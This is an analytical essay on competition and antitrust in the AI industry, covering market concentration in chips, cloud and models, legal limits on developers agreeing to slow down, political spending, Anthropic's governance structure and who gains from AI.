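AI depends on a chain of products, and some links have very few suppliers. *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman's article for the Law and Political Economy Project, divides the chain into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC dominates chip manufacturing, and Nvidia dominates chip design. Three companies lead cloud computing. More companies supply models, and many supply applications.

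Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, reports that Amazon had 31% of the cloud market in early 2024, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%. Those three shares contribute 1,658 points and smaller companies add a few more, so the market was just below the 1,800 threshold.

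The market for models was more concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, which gives a score of at least 2,770 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. But Menlo had put OpenAI's share at 50% in 2023 and Anthropic's at 12%, so a leading firm that falls behind can still lose business to rivals in a market with few sellers.

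### What pushes towards fewer developers

Cost is the main barrier to new frontier developers. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, mostly in its cloud business. Corrigan, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses OpenAI to show how high costs can tie a start-up to a larger company. Running ChatGPT soon after launch cost an estimated $700,000 a day. In January 2023 Microsoft invested $10 billion in cash and computing credits. In return, it became OpenAI's only cloud supplier, gained a licence to its models, and would receive 75% of its profits until the investment was recovered. OpenAI later renegotiated and now buys computing power from several suppliers, but few start-ups have such a popular product to bargain with.

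Cloud owners also compete with the developers that rent from them. They can charge rivals more or favour their own models in products they control. Google, for example, made Gemini the default assistant on its Pixel phones. Developers can also use data from popular products to improve them, which attracts more users.

AI that speeds up AI research could make a small lead much more valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its own successors. If models' abilities double every year, a three-month lead makes a developer's model 19% better than its rival's, but if they double every three months, the same lead makes it twice as good. The leading developer could also keep its best model for its own research, where customers and rivals would not see it.

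So far, rivals have kept catching up. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third in November 2026, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, it found that Neon matched Anthropic's best model at coding for about half the cost per task. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models, which limits what developers can charge for anything but their newest abilities. Corrigan warns that large companies may release open models to draw other developers into their own products, and could release fewer if that stopped being profitable.

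### What regulators should do about it

Chilson told Congress in 2025 that AI had "no signs of winner-take-all dynamics". He cited a map of the industry with 2,011 companies, 578 of them new in a year, and noted that in 2024 11 developers had produced models as good as GPT-4. The number of companies is weak evidence about competition at the frontier, because most of them do not train frontier models. The 11 developers are better evidence that followers catch up, although the model they matched had been released the year before.

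Corrigan agrees that the markets for models and applications look fairly dynamic now, but expects them to consolidate. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the future, and about whether governments or large companies are the greater threat to competition:

| | Chilson | Corrigan | Sitaraman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threat | Overregulation | Large companies' control of computing power, data, models and distribution | Monopolies and oligopolies, especially in chips and clouds |
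| Computing power | Stop governments from restricting access to it | Make it easier to switch clouds, and consider a public cloud | Require equal access and build a public cloud |
| Models and data | Release federal data and limit developers' liability | Fund small and open models, and let users move their data | Make systems work together so that customers can switch |
| Company structure | Leave it alone | Consider separating clouds from companies' other businesses | Separate the layers of the industry |

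Anthropic and OpenAI together had about two thirds of the market Menlo measured, so cloud companies had not driven out the developers that rented computing from them. This only partly supports Chilson, because Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. The cloud companies therefore profit when these developers succeed and have less reason to drive them out.

Some historical evidence supports intervention. In 1956 an antitrust settlement required the telephone monopoly AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents without charge. Corrigan cites research that found a 15% increase in later inventions outside telecommunications that built on those patents. But antitrust cases can last for years, and frontier AI changes within months. Rules that make it easier to switch cloud providers would work sooner and fit reasonably well with light-touch regulation. Splitting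 up companies or building a public cloud would require a much more active state.

### More rivals or more private power

Cheaper computing power would also help more companies join the race, and in most models of racing, more developers mean more danger. But having fewer developers brings other dangers. If a monopolist's model failed, customers could not switch to a competitor, and a government that relied on the model for defence might hesitate to punish the company. A monopolist may also withhold useful products. AT&T invented an answering machine and a speakerphone but did not release them because it feared they would harm its existing business.

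Having several developers offers little protection if their models are nearly identical. Corrigan calls this a "digital monoculture", in which models share the same weaknesses, so one method of attack could work on all of them.

A limit on every developer's pace would remove much of the conflict, since a new rival could offer customers another choice without making the others hurry. Without such a limit, regulators could concentrate on promoting competition that adds little to the race. For example, they could stop Microsoft from favouring one chatbot in its office software. This would give customers more choice, and it would do much less than cheap computing power to help another developer reach the frontier.

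### Whether developers may agree to slow down

Developers cannot easily agree on a common pace. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those between rivals to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which compares how an agreement harms competition with how it helps.

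Safety is hard to count as a benefit in that comparison. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a society that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price argued that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Supreme Court replied that nobody can defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers could probably legally agree on a test for dangerous abilities, because they would still compete to build better models. An agreement to release nothing new for six months would look much more like a limit on output.

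Firms can also use safety as a cover for collusion. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting it.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that four AI subscribers filed a proposed class action in California on 18 September over an alleged agreement to slow AI progress. They allege that the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three publicly agreed with it. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less, but they do not object to a company slowing down alone or asking the government for rules.

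The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement if they have only public statements, because courts want evidence that companies committed to acting together. The White House Accord, signed later that month, left each company free to set its own pace.

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Companies later sought a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

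Critics on the left were just as hostile. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. A joint slowdown could help the leader keep its place, but that motive does not explain why Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, also responded favourably.

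Companies have little official guidance on how they may cooperate with competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on the subject in December 2024. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were updating the guidelines, which they had last issued in 2000.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For instance, the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a legal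 defence against antitrust claims.

A review letter could make companies comfortable about sharing test results, but it would be a weak basis for a long slowdown because customers could still sue. A law that set the pace of AI development would avoid this problem, since companies do not break antitrust law by obeying a statute. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

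### Money in elections

AI companies and their backers also try to influence who writes the rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own political funds.

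These sums are large for politics but small for the industry. Suppose a rule would delay a model by a month and cost a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue about $830 million. Spending $125 million to oppose the rule would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of passage by more than 15 percentage points.

The money did not prevent voters from electing a Congress that wants heavier AI rules. It may still discourage legislators from sponsoring a bill, which is hard to measure because the bill is never introduced. Anthropic's donation makes the contest less one-sided, but candidates who support safeguards may then depend on an AI company for money too.

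### Who can remove the people in charge

Shareholders of an ordinary public company can vote out its directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 sets out a different arrangement, described in Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of the directors. One special share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The seven co-founders hold that share through their own company, and their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

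This private arrangement within the firm protects decisions such as the November delay from impatient investors, but it also prevents those investors from stopping the founders if they take too much risk. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares but would keep their votes. If they owned 10% of the company before the donations, they would own 2% afterwards and still decide most questions.

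The trust is the main internal check, because the directors it elects could remove Amodei. Its independence depends on who chooses the trustees and who can amend its powers, which don't expire but can be changed. Outsiders who bear the risks, such as the hospital, have no vote.

OpenAI's history shows that the legal power to remove a company's leaders may not be enough to hold them accountable. Its non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. The board could not keep the company together without Altman, and he was back within five days. A trust that tried to remove Anthropic's leaders could face the same problem, especially if the staff trusted the founders more than the trustees.

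Governments can still discipline AI companies, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed. A government would lose some of that power if its hospitals, banks and army all relied on one developer, because shutting down that developer's models would harm them too.

### Who gets the gains

Competition spreads the benefits of a technology when companies cut prices to win customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War. If AI followed this pattern, its users would gain far more than its owners.

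Investors may be hoping for a different pattern. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion, roughly as much as the United States produces in a year. Such figures are sales pitches, but a company could earn that much only by doing a great deal of the work that people are now paid to do. A translator who loses most of her income gains little from cheaper software. Markets also respond more to people with more money, so developers have a weak incentive to work on diseases that mainly affect the poor.

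Taxes and public spending can correct much of this, though perhaps not at today's rates. Suppose AI turns $1 trillion of wages into company profits. If the government taxed those wages at 30% but taxes the profits at 21%, the US federal corporate rate, its revenue falls from $300 billion to $210 billion just as more people need help. Revenue would recover if AI also raised those profits to about $1.43 trillion. Otherwise the government would have to raise taxes on profits or on the people who receive them.

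Anthropic has proposed some remedies of this kind. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger social safety net. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. The founders' gifts could also be very large, but the founders would choose who benefited.

National taxes do less for people abroad than for people at home. A call centre in the Philippines may lose its work to an American AI model, while the developer pays most of its tax in the United States. Worldwide share ownership would help only those who could afford shares, so workers without them would depend on cheaper services, foreign aid or their own government's ability to tax the developer's local sales.

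Sitaraman warns that powerful companies may also block redistribution that voters want. This is a reason to change the tax rules early, because once a few owners held most of the gains, they could easily fund a campaign against a new tax.
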